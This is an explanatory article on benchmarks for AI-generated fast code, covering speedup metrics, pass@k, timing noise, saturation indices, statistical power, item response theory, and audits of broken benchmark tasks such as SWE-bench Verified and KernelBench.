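# Benchmark saturation and the choice of metrics for AI systems that write fast code

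## How benchmarks of fast code work

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, used to compare AI systems. Most programming benchmarks test whether code is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced a well-known one, HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written problems. Each problem has a short description of a function and, on average, 7.7 unit tests, which are small checks that call the function and compare its output with the right answer. Code that passes every test counts as a solution, regardless of how fast it runs.

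Benchmarks of performance-oriented code generation test whether an AI system can write code that is correct and also runs faster than some existing code. Correct code can still be very slow. *EffiBench* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two AI systems wrote programs to merge two sorted lists into one. The program from GitHub's coding assistant Copilot joins the lists end to end and then runs a bubble sort over the result, so its runtime grows with the square of the combined length. GPT-4's program goes through both lists once and takes the smaller element each time, so its runtime grows only in proportion to the combined length. The difference is unnoticeable with ten elements, but with a million, the first program can need around half a trillion comparisons, while the second needs at most a million.

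### One task from prompt to score

Suppose a data-analysis library has a slow function for grouping the rows of a table. To build a benchmark task around it, someone first freezes a copy of the library as the starting code. They then write a workload, the program and inputs used to measure every solution's runtime. Here the workload is a script that groups one large table, which takes the old function 10 seconds. The old function is also the baseline, the code whose runtime the new code has to beat. The task also needs correctness tests, which check that the new function still returns the right groups. Many benchmarks add a reference solution, an expert's optimization of the same code, as a target. Finally, a scoring rule turns the test results and runtimes into a number.

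The model gets the library, the workload and an instruction to make the workload run faster without changing what the code does, but it does not get the expert's reference solution. It returns a changed function, and the benchmark's software runs the tests and times the workload. Speedup is the old runtime divided by the new one. If the model's function passes the tests and cuts the runtime from 10 seconds to 4, its speedup is 10/4 = 2.5. The expert's version takes 2 seconds, a speedup of 5. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) divides the model's speedup by the expert's to get a speedup ratio, which is 2.5/5 = 0.5 in this example. A ratio of 1 means the model matched the expert. The old runtime cancels out in that division, so the ratio equals the expert's runtime divided by the model's.

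The same 4-second function scores quite differently under other rules. *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selected its tasks by the share of the old runtime that a code change saves. *PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores the share of the gap between baseline and reference that the model closes, capped at 100%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Model (4 s) | Expert (2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
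| Speedup | old runtime / new runtime | 2.5 | 5 |
| Speedup ratio | speedup / expert's speedup | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of runtime saved | (old − new) / old | 60% | 80% |
| Share of gap closed | (old − new) / (old − expert's) | 75% | 100% |

So "0.5" and "75%" can describe the same code. Under a rule that only counts successful tasks, this function would pass if the bar were the baseline and fail if it were the expert.

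Jing and colleagues give the new function no credit for speed if it fails a test. The scores therefore depend on the tests, which can be wrong. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the programs that generate EffiBench's test cases. A later validation run in *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026) found defects in 122 of the 1,000 problems, all in the generated tests rather than the human solutions.

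A model can rewrite one short function in a single reply, but to work on a library with hundreds of files it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it open and edit files, run code, read the errors and try again. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used the open-source scaffold OpenHands, which provides a file editor and a command line. It allowed three hours per task and 20 minutes per step, since the model may have to recompile a large C or C++ project after each change. A score on such a task depends on the scaffold and the time limits as well as the model.

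### Repeated attempts and noisy clocks

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield a working program once and a broken one the next time. Benchmarks usually account for this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes the tests. The score depends heavily on k. The Codex model of Chen and colleagues solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

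Running exactly k attempts gives an erratic estimate, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n, count the c attempts that pass, and compute for each problem

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all fail. With 10 attempts of which 2 pass, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.8⁵, gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.)

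Chen and colleagues also point out that pass@k measures the best of k attempts and assumes that whoever picks it already knows the tests. A programmer who wants one suggestion from an autocomplete tool has no such help. The assumption seems easier to meet for speed, because anyone with trustworthy tests and a workload can time k candidates and keep the fastest correct one.

Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) do this in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* and call it best@k. Ma and colleagues allow only one attempt. They argue that no maintainer has time to review several versions of the same change, and that a model in a scaffold can try many edits before it submits one.

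A program's runtime varies from run to run with server load and operating system behavior, a problem that pass/fail tests mostly avoid. Shypula and colleagues timed 500 pairs of programs in which the "slow" and "fast" programs were identical, so every speedup should have been 1. The mean was 1.12, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. Some upward bias is expected from averaging ratios. If one run takes 1 second and another takes 1.5, the speedup is 1.5 in one order and 0.67 in the other, which averages 1.08. Keeping the fastest of k attempts can increase the bias because it favors lucky timings.

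Runtime also has no natural maximum score, whereas a test pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Shypula and colleagues illustrate their task with a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, and a faster version that computes N(N+1)/2 directly. The speedup grows with N, so the choice of workload largely determines the possible gain. Models can also exceed the speedup of the best human code. On their test problems, the fastest of 40 samples per problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 gave an average speedup of 9.64, compared with 9.56 for the fastest human submissions. Any computation has some physical minimum runtime on a given chip, but tasks rarely include that figure.

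### From single functions to whole repositories

The first benchmarks of fast code timed single functions or short stand-alone programs. Shypula and colleagues built PIE from programming-contest entries, pairing a programmer's slow solution with a later one by the same programmer that ran more than 10% faster. They timed the programs on a simulated processor, which gives the same runtime on every run. EffiBench took 1,000 problems from the interview-practice site LeetCode and measured memory as well as time. Models started from a problem description instead of slow code, and Huang and colleagues compared the result with a highly rated human solution.

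Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, built a benchmark called EvalPerf with more demanding inputs. Tests written for correctness tend to be so small that fast and slow programs finish almost together, and the differences in measured time are mostly noise. They had a language model write input generators and doubled the size setting until some solution ran out of time or memory. The inputs also had to be of the right kind. For example, a program that checks for prime numbers rejects most large numbers at once, so the demanding inputs are large primes. They also counted processor instructions instead of seconds. Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EffiBench-X*, added five more programming languages to Python and favored problems released after October 2023, which models were less likely to have seen in training.

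*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. A kernel is a small, low-level program that performs a computation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Each of the 250 tasks supplies code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the exact size of the inputs. The model can replace any part of this code with its own kernels. A hundred tasks contain one operation, a hundred contain a short sequence that a good kernel can merge into one step, and fifty contain a whole neural network. The baseline is PyTorch itself, which already uses expert-tuned kernels for many single operations. KernelBench has no reference solutions because Ouyang and colleagues expected people to run it on many kinds of hardware, and a kernel that is fast on one chip may not be fast on another.

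Third-generation benchmarks give the model a complete open-source project. Each task is based on a past change in which a developer made the project's code faster, and that change serves as the reference solution. GSO, by Shetty and colleagues, has 102 such tasks from 10 codebases, and about 60% of them require changes outside Python, often in lower-level code. It gives the model a performance test instead of a written description of the problem. SWE-Perf has 140 tasks, which He and colleagues filtered from more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project). They tell the model which functions to speed up and use the project's existing unit tests as the workload.

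Using unit tests to measure speed is open to dispute. Unit tests are designed to run quickly, and those in SWE-Perf take an average of 0.28 seconds before any optimization, so the problem Liu and colleagues describe with small inputs can recur. SWE-Perf guards against it by doing warm-up runs, repeating each test 20 times and removing outliers. Ma and colleagues object to using unit tests because developers normally keep performance tests separate from correctness tests, and they think a benchmark should do the same. They wrote separate workloads by hand for the 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, and the model has to find out which of the project's tests its changes might break.

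Newer collections cover a wider range of software. PerfCodeBench's 1,854 tasks are written in six languages and range from data compression to GPU code. *CppPerf* (2026) contains 347 performance patches from 42 C++ projects.

### Why the scores matter beyond engineering

Faster kernels help AI research by letting a company train and run larger models on the chips it already has. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* therefore treats kernel writing as early evidence of how far AI can automate AI research. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI until society can no longer adapt in time.

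KernelBench provides limited evidence of how well AI systems write fast code. Its tasks use one GPU and cover running a model but not training it, and the benchmark doesn't compare AI systems with people doing the same work. METR got much larger speedups than the original test by building a better scaffold, but cautioned that its results did not show that AI could take over the work of expert kernel engineers.

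Companies' safety policies refer to the same capability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a threshold for automated AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, defined in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress (Anthropic, 2026). The system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes a kernels task among the tests of AI research ability. The September *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) rates the risk from automated research as low because the model remains well below the level of Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

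Judgments like this one depend on tests where a stronger model can still score noticeably higher, and such tests are becoming scarce. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests could no longer show such differences by its February 2026 risk report. The company based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

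## What saturation is and how to measure it

A benchmark can rank AI systems only if their scores differ by more than its measurement error. Its discriminative power is its ability to separate systems by more than this error, and it depends on the systems as well as the tasks. HumanEval can easily separate the 2021 Codex model from a current one, but *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a test on which the best models now get nearly identical scores.

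A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems and their scores are near the maximum. It is stagnant when it no longer separates them but their scores are still well below the maximum. The distinction matters because a stagnant benchmark may become useful again. Akhtar and colleagues note that a new kind of model, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools, can spread the scores out again.

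Headroom is how much a better system could improve on the current best score. If the best model scores 40% and a quarter of the tasks are broken so that no system can pass them, the gap to 100% is 60 points, but the headroom is only 35. A threshold metric, which is the share of tasks on which the code is correct and reaches a set speed, has a clear nominal limit of 100%, but it's much harder to say when an average speedup is near its maximum.

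Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation neutral, since on a valid benchmark it may mean that models have mastered the task and can reliably do what the benchmark was built to test. It may also mean that the test is too small or too coarse to show their remaining weaknesses.

### Five models at 40%

Suppose five models score 39%, 40%, 40%, 41% and 42% on a benchmark with 100 tasks. The best and worst models differ by 3 points, but with a fresh set of 100 similar tasks, chance alone would typically change that difference by about 7 points, so the benchmark cannot distinguish between these models. Whether this is saturation or stagnation depends on the 58 tasks that the best model fails.

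If those tasks are hard but possible, the benchmark is stagnant, with 58 points of headroom, and a better model could score 70% next month. If 55 of them are broken, the highest possible score is 45%, so the benchmark is close to saturated and the models may have mastered most of the tasks that work. The five scores are the same in both cases, so someone has to examine the tasks to tell which is true.

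The number of tasks matters too, because with 10,000 tasks instead of 100, the chance variation would shrink to about 0.7 points. A 3-point difference between the best and worst scores would then be unlikely to be due to chance, and the same five scores would show neither saturation nor stagnation.

Equal scores also don't imply equal abilities. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported a three-way tie on its software engineering benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each solved 33 tasks, and the next model was over 4 points behind. But only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, while 55 were solved by at least one. If the models had the same strengths, both numbers would be close to 33. Repeated attempts did separate them. Over three attempts per task, Claude Fable 5 ranked first both in tasks solved at least once and in tasks solved all three times.

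Ties happen at higher scores as well. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line, the top two entries scored 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0. The score at which entries tie isn't enough to distinguish saturation from stagnation, because 83% could be well short of what is possible and 40% could be at the limit.

Some researchers use a fixed threshold instead. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which compares 41 models at sorting user requests by purpose, defines a benchmark as saturated when more than half of the models exceed 80% accuracy. This rule is simple to apply, but it mostly measures how easy the benchmark is for a typical model. A benchmark with scores spread evenly from 81% to 99% would count as saturated even though it separates the models well, while one on which five models tied at 40% would not, even though it doesn't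 separate them at all.

### An index based on the top five scores

Akhtar and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the benchmark's ceiling, as inferred from the results so far. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is stagnant. They don't use human performance as the ceiling, because human scores are often missing or inconsistent, and because models can score above the human level and still differ clearly from each other.

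Their method uses the scores of the best and the fifth-best model, $s_1$ and $s_5$, written as fractions. Each score has a standard error, which is roughly how much it would vary if someone drew a new set of similar tasks. For a share of solved tasks, the usual estimate is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks. Akhtar and colleagues replace $n$ with a much smaller "effective" sample size, by default its square root. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then

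$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

They made this change because their benchmarks range from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand. With the full $n$, the largest benchmarks would have had tiny standard errors and looked unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

The next step divides the gap between first and fifth by this error and turns the result into an index between 0 and 1:

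$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the gap is small compared with the error, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. By the usual 95% test, the two scores are distinguishable only if R exceeds 1.96.

The formula suits GSO, which scores each task as solved or not. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, collected the scores of eight submissions that had appeared on both GSO and SWE-fficiency by the end of April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was first on GSO with 41.18%, or 42 of 102 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fifth with 14.71%, or 15 tasks. The effective sample size is √102, or about 10.1, so

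$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{0.4118 \times 0.5882 + 0.1471 \times 0.8529}{10.1}} \approx 0.19$$

The gap is 0.265, which makes R about 1.39 and the index about 0.15. Akhtar and colleagues class that as low saturation. But R is below 1.96, so their 95% test can't distinguish a model that solved 42 tasks from one that solved 15. If the formula uses all 102 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.06 and the gap is 4.4 standard errors, which leaves almost no doubt that the two submissions differ.

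Converting the limits of the bins back into values of R shows where the contradiction comes from:

| Saturation | Index | R | Examples, with their R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 | LiveBench (0.11), Math-500 (0.30) |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 | LiveCodeBench (0.51) |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 | TruthfulQA (0.78) |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 | Humanity's Last Exam (1.23), GSO in April 2026 (1.39) |
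| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 | |

The cutoff of 1.96 lies near the high-R end of the "low" bin, so most benchmarks with "low" saturation fail the test for telling the top models apart. Akhtar and colleagues write that one of these, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, retains strong discriminative power, although its R of 1.23 is well below the cutoff.

The square root is the main reason the test is so hard to pass. On GSO, the fifth model would have had to solve 7 or fewer tasks to differ significantly from a model that solved 42. An effective size of 10 could be about right if the tasks within each of GSO's 10 codebases were so similar that a model solved either all of them or none. Without evidence of that, the square root is a convention for comparing benchmarks of very different sizes, and R shouldn't be read as an ordinary significance test.

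The bigger problem is that the index has no term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. They acknowledge that a high index can reflect stagnation, which is how they interpret LiveBench's index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%. The formula even conflicts with the second condition. Because $s(1-s)$ is largest at 50%, the same gap between scores gives a higher index in the middle of the scale than near the top. On a benchmark with 1,000 tasks, scores of 95% and 90% give an index of 0.56, while scores of 50% and 45% give 0.85.

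*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) examines the index alongside the best score on each benchmark. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores, but most of the writing benchmarks had high saturation and top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes the low plateau in writing to ambiguity, because the right text depends on tastes that no prompt fully specifies. In this theory, code with a complete specification has no such limit, so if scores for fast code level off at 40%, the cause is more likely to be the models, the tasks or information missing from the prompt.

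Later results for GSO, the benchmark by Shetty and colleagues, show how fast the index can change. The top five entries score 44.1%, 42.4%, 40.2%, 34.8% and 33.3%, which gives an R of 0.50 and an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation. Two of the five are Claude Opus 4.6 with different settings. Replacing the weaker one with the next model, GPT-5.2 at 32.2%, still gives an index of 0.73. Some entries lack results for a few tasks, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable. Even with the full sample size, the gap between first and fifth is only 1.6 standard errors, so the choice of sample size no longer changes the conclusion.

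The best score had risen by only about 3 points. The index jumped mostly because newer models had caught up with the leader. The top entry still failed more than half of the tasks. This is stagnation if a better model could solve a good share of those tasks, and closer to saturation if it couldn't.

The standard error above applies to scores that average a bounded result over a fixed set of tasks. SWE-fficiency averages speedup ratios, which have no upper limit, so an index for it would need a different estimate of the error. Akhtar and colleagues suggest bootstrapping (recomputing the score on many random resamples of the tasks) or repeating the evaluation.

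### What the index shows across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen mainly because AI developers often report results on them. They found that 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Several of the 60 benchmarks test programming, including HumanEval and SWE-bench, but none scores the speed of the code.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Of those released in the past 24 months, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. This trend wasn't statistically significant by itself, but in a regression that included the other properties, age and the number of test items had the most consistent associations with the index. Akhtar and colleagues think age matters because developers repeatedly optimize against a fixed target, though their data can't establish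 the cause.

Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated. A larger $n$ makes the standard error smaller, which raises R and lowers the index even if the scores are no further apart. The regression therefore can't show that adding tasks spreads out the best models' scores. More tasks do, however, make a given difference easier to detect.

Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping test questions private slows saturation. They therefore reject their hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a substantial effect. There is stronger evidence that answer format makes little difference, since the 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice, and the two groups were of similar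 age. This finding is relevant to benchmarks for fast code, which all have open-ended answers. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer, as they were less saturated than others of comparable age.

How many benchmarks count as saturated depends a lot on the index's settings. When Akhtar and colleagues used the top three models instead of the top five, only 48.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin. The share was 18.3% when they used the full sample size instead of its square root, and 23.3% when they ignored sample size. They report that most of these moves were between neighboring bins. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The index is therefore reasonably good for comparing how bunched the scores are on different benchmarks, but the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is much less reliable.

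### The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

A more direct approach is to calculate how large a gap between two models a benchmark can detect. Suppose each task is either solved or not, both models score near 30%, and their errors are independent. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 / n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks. For GSO's 102 tasks that is 6.4 points, and the measured gap must be 1.96 times that, or about 13 points, to pass the 95% test. For SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, a gap of 6 points is enough.

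Even these figures are optimistic for someone planning a study. If the true gap between two models is exactly 13 points, the measured gap will fall below 13 by chance about half the time, and the test will miss it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that a study would detect with a chosen probability. For the usual probability of 80%, that gap is about 2.8 standard errors.

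| Number of tasks | Measured gap needed for significance | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 102 (GSO) | 13 points | 18 points |
| 140 (SWE-Perf) | 11 points | 15 points |
| 250 (KernelBench) | 8 points | 11 points |
| 498 (SWE-fficiency) | 6 points | 8 points |
| 1,854 (PerfCodeBench) | 3 points | 4 points |

The table treats every benchmark as if it scored tasks as solved or unsolved, although several of them use other metrics. Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many tasks. To detect a true difference of 3 points near 30%, a benchmark would need about 3,700 tasks. These numbers put small differences on a leaderboard in perspective. In the April results, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were second and third on GSO with 27.45% and 26.47%, a difference of one task. (Comparing two models task by task can reduce the error if they tend to succeed on the same tasks.)

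Running each task several times also helps, up to a point. Miller divides the error into a part due to the choice of tasks and a part due to randomness in the model's answers, and extra attempts reduce only the second part. In Miller's worked example, with 198 questions and assumed values for both parts, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. However, ten runs of GSO could take up to 30 hours per task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to run a small pilot to estimate the variance, then calculate what difference a fixed set of tasks can detect before paying for the full evaluation.

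Related tasks have the opposite effect. On the reading test DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large after accounting for the grouping. Benchmarks of whole repositories also have grouped tasks. All of SWE-fficiency's, for example, come from 9 codebases. If a model that does well on one task in a codebase tends to do well on the others, the detectable gaps are larger than the table suggests, by an amount that depends on the strength of that correlation.

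### Item response theory

All of these calculations start from the share of tasks solved, which gives each task the same weight. But a task that every model solves or every model fails provides no information about which model is better. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the common two-parameter version for language models. The probability that a model solves a task is

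$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d(\theta - z)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, z is the task's difficulty and d is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of solving the task.

The Fisher information measures how much one result reveals about a model's ability, and in this version it equals $d^2 p(1-p)$. It is highest at p = 0.5, where $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, so a task is most informative about systems that have an even chance of solving it. If the model solves a task 95% or 5% of the time, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475, about a fifth of the maximum. At 99% or 1%, it is about a twenty-fifth.

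A benchmark score can stay near 40% even as models get much better, if hardly any task is near their level. For example, a model might score about 40% on each of two benchmarks of 102 tasks, all with d = 1. On the first, it has a 40% chance of solving each task. On the second, it has a 98% chance on each of 40 tasks and a 2% chance on each of the other 62. Raising the model's ability by one unit multiplies its odds of success on every task by about 2.7. This raises its expected score from 40% to 64% on the first benchmark, but only from about 40% to 42% on the second. The plateau on the second benchmark could end suddenly once models get good enough to solve the harder group.

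The main practical use so far is adaptive testing, which picks the next question based on earlier answers. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) describes a version in which each model first gets 10 questions. The evaluators estimate its ability from the answers, then add the remaining question with the highest Fisher information at that estimate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites a 2025 study by Kipnis and colleagues that reduced six benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 items. Savings on that scale would help benchmarks for fast code, where a single attempt can take hours.

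Plain averages can mislead on smaller tests because a model that happens to get easier questions will score higher. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) makes this point and notes that item response theory corrects for difficulty, but that estimating each question's difficulty takes substantial resources. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) selects items adaptively, using 10 to 500 per benchmark. It also measures saturation by how consistently a single model's estimated performance rises during training. This shows whether a benchmark registers progress, which is slightly different from whether it separates the current leaders.

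Benchmarks of fast code have few results to fit such a model on. The published GSO results cover 102 tasks and 21 entries, so each task's two parameters have to be estimated from at most 21 passes and failures. The published results for KernelBench, by Ouyang and colleagues, cover 250 tasks and 19 entries, but they record correctness, not speed. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) refers to simulations, also from 2026, of how having few models and many questions affects the estimates. The Stanford AIMS Lab also points out that the estimated ability belongs to the model and its scaffold together.

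The method is weakest for tasks that no system has solved, because the results give only a lower bound on their difficulty. A very hard task and an impossible one both produce only failures, so the data can't show how much of the remaining 60% is headroom.

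## What a score far below 100% can mean

A model that solves 40 of a benchmark's 100 tasks can fail each of the others for one of four reasons. The task may be broken, so that nobody can pass it. The model may be able to solve it with better elicitation, which is the effort evaluators put into the scaffold, prompts, number of attempts and budget. The task may be too hard for this model, but another system may already solve it. Or it may be beyond every current system.

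Suppose someone investigates the 60 failed tasks and finds the following:

| Why the model failed | Tasks | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can pass the task | 15 | Engineers check the description, tests and reference solution |
| The model needed better elicitation | 12 | Rerun the same model with a better scaffold or a larger budget |
| Another system already solves the task | 20 | Compare the systems' results task by task |
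| No current system solves the task | 13 | Count what remains |

The broken tasks put the effective ceiling, the highest score any system could reach, at 85%. The model's headroom is therefore 45 points, but only 13 tasks show something that current AI can't do. A better scaffold might let the model solve a task that another system also solves. Such a task fits more than one row, so the counts depend on the order of the checks. The last row contains the remaining tasks, including any that the earlier checks wrongly miss.

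### Tasks that nobody can pass

The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs rather than write fast code. Each task gives the model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests, taken from the developers' own fix, check that the model's change works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI released it in August 2024 to repair an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

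The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human.

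The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that only one particular implementation could pass. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report doesn't mention, so a correct fix with any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but the tests cover three, because the developers had fixed all three at once.

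Since 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark was flawed. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest achievable score was 83.6%. The best model was less than 3 points below that, although a reader would have assumed from its score that it had 19 points left to gain.

Later models scored above that ceiling. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 failed only 22 or 23 tasks in an average run, so it must have passed roughly 60 or more of the 82 flawed ones.

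GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Some of them were probably just very hard. A model can sometimes guess what a strict test requires, as OpenAI acknowledges in the case of `get_annotation`. The other likely explanation is contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. One of the 31 tasks, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly specify. When GPT-5.2 worked on this task, its written reasoning mentioned that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

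OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or fixes word for word. This test didn't measure how much of a 95.5% score comes from memory. But when a score exceeds the estimated ceiling, either the estimate is too low or the score partly reflects something other than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

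Estimates of the ceiling also differ between auditors. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but it had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%, which would put the ceiling at 90–95%. That range fits the June scores better than OpenAI's figure does. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its servers, for example because their tests need internet access. Systems tested on a different setup had solved 11 of the 16, so whether a task is passable can depend on where it runs.

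OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the same thing happened there. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. In a parallel review, engineers working five to a task put the number at 249. In one case described by The Decoder, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

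The best score is 80.3%, about 10 points above the 70% that would be possible if models failed every broken task. This is partly because some broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The agents gave this as the problem for 4.1% of the benchmark, and it was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4%. If those tasks are counted as passable, the ceiling rises to about 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers'. Both are still below 80.3%, so the best models also passed some tasks that the auditors thought were unfair to them.

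Lenient tests raise scores and strict tests lower them, so the effective ceiling depends on more than the number of broken tasks. The first audit couldn't measure leniency well because it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, which would rarely include tasks with tests that almost anything passes.

Benchmarks of fast code are probably less prone to the `get_annotation` problem, because the model has to preserve what the code already does and the tests can call existing functions. But a speed target can still be out of reach, for example if part of the expert's measured speedup came from timing noise and can't be reproduced.

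### Capability that the evaluators didn't elicit

KernelBench shows how far a score can understate what a model can do. In 2025, METR reanalyzed the original results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. For each task, it took the fastest correct kernel from any of the three models, then averaged the speedups with a geometric mean. If no kernel beat the PyTorch code, the task counted as a speedup of 1. The average was only 1.05, less than the speedup from turning on PyTorch's built-in compiler. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the models were useless for writing fast kernels.

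METR then built a scaffold called KernelAgent, which runs eight attempts at a task in parallel and checks and times each kernel. Whenever an attempt finishes, the scaffold starts a new one from either the original code or one of the kernels so far, choosing based on speedup. The models also got documentation for Triton and CUDA, two ways of programming GPUs. Each model had 300 attempts per task, except o1, which cost eight times as much and had 40.

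With this scaffold, the same three models reached an average speedup of 1.81, though METR had also removed 45 unsuitable tasks and added 14 harder ones. Adding a newer model, o3-mini, raised the combined figure to 2.01. So most of the improvement over the original result came from better elicitation of the old models.

The models could have gone beyond 1.81, since speedups followed a smooth power law in the number of attempts and were still rising at 200 to 300 attempts. METR had spent about four engineer-weeks on the whole project. It also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions, which closed almost all of the gap to o3-mini on the new, harder tasks, but this result is uncertain because there were only 14 such tasks.

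METR argues that the effort spent on a task should match the economic value of the work, even though 300 attempts could be said to measure brute force more than ability. The original test spent less than a dollar per task, while METR spent up to $35, and companies often pay human engineers thousands of dollars for a kernel. METR estimates that optimizing a program with o3-mini pays for itself after the program has run for 27 hours on one high-end GPU. The larger budget is more realistic for estimating what AI could do for someone with money at stake, but equal budgets matter more than large ones when comparing two models.

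Even with the better scaffold, the models' kernels were never as sophisticated as the best open-source work by experts, such as FlashAttention 2, a fast kernel for a central operation in language models. METR's agents couldn't adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints when prompted to. METR blamed this partly on limits of the scaffold, so even here it's hard to be sure that the model was the obstacle.

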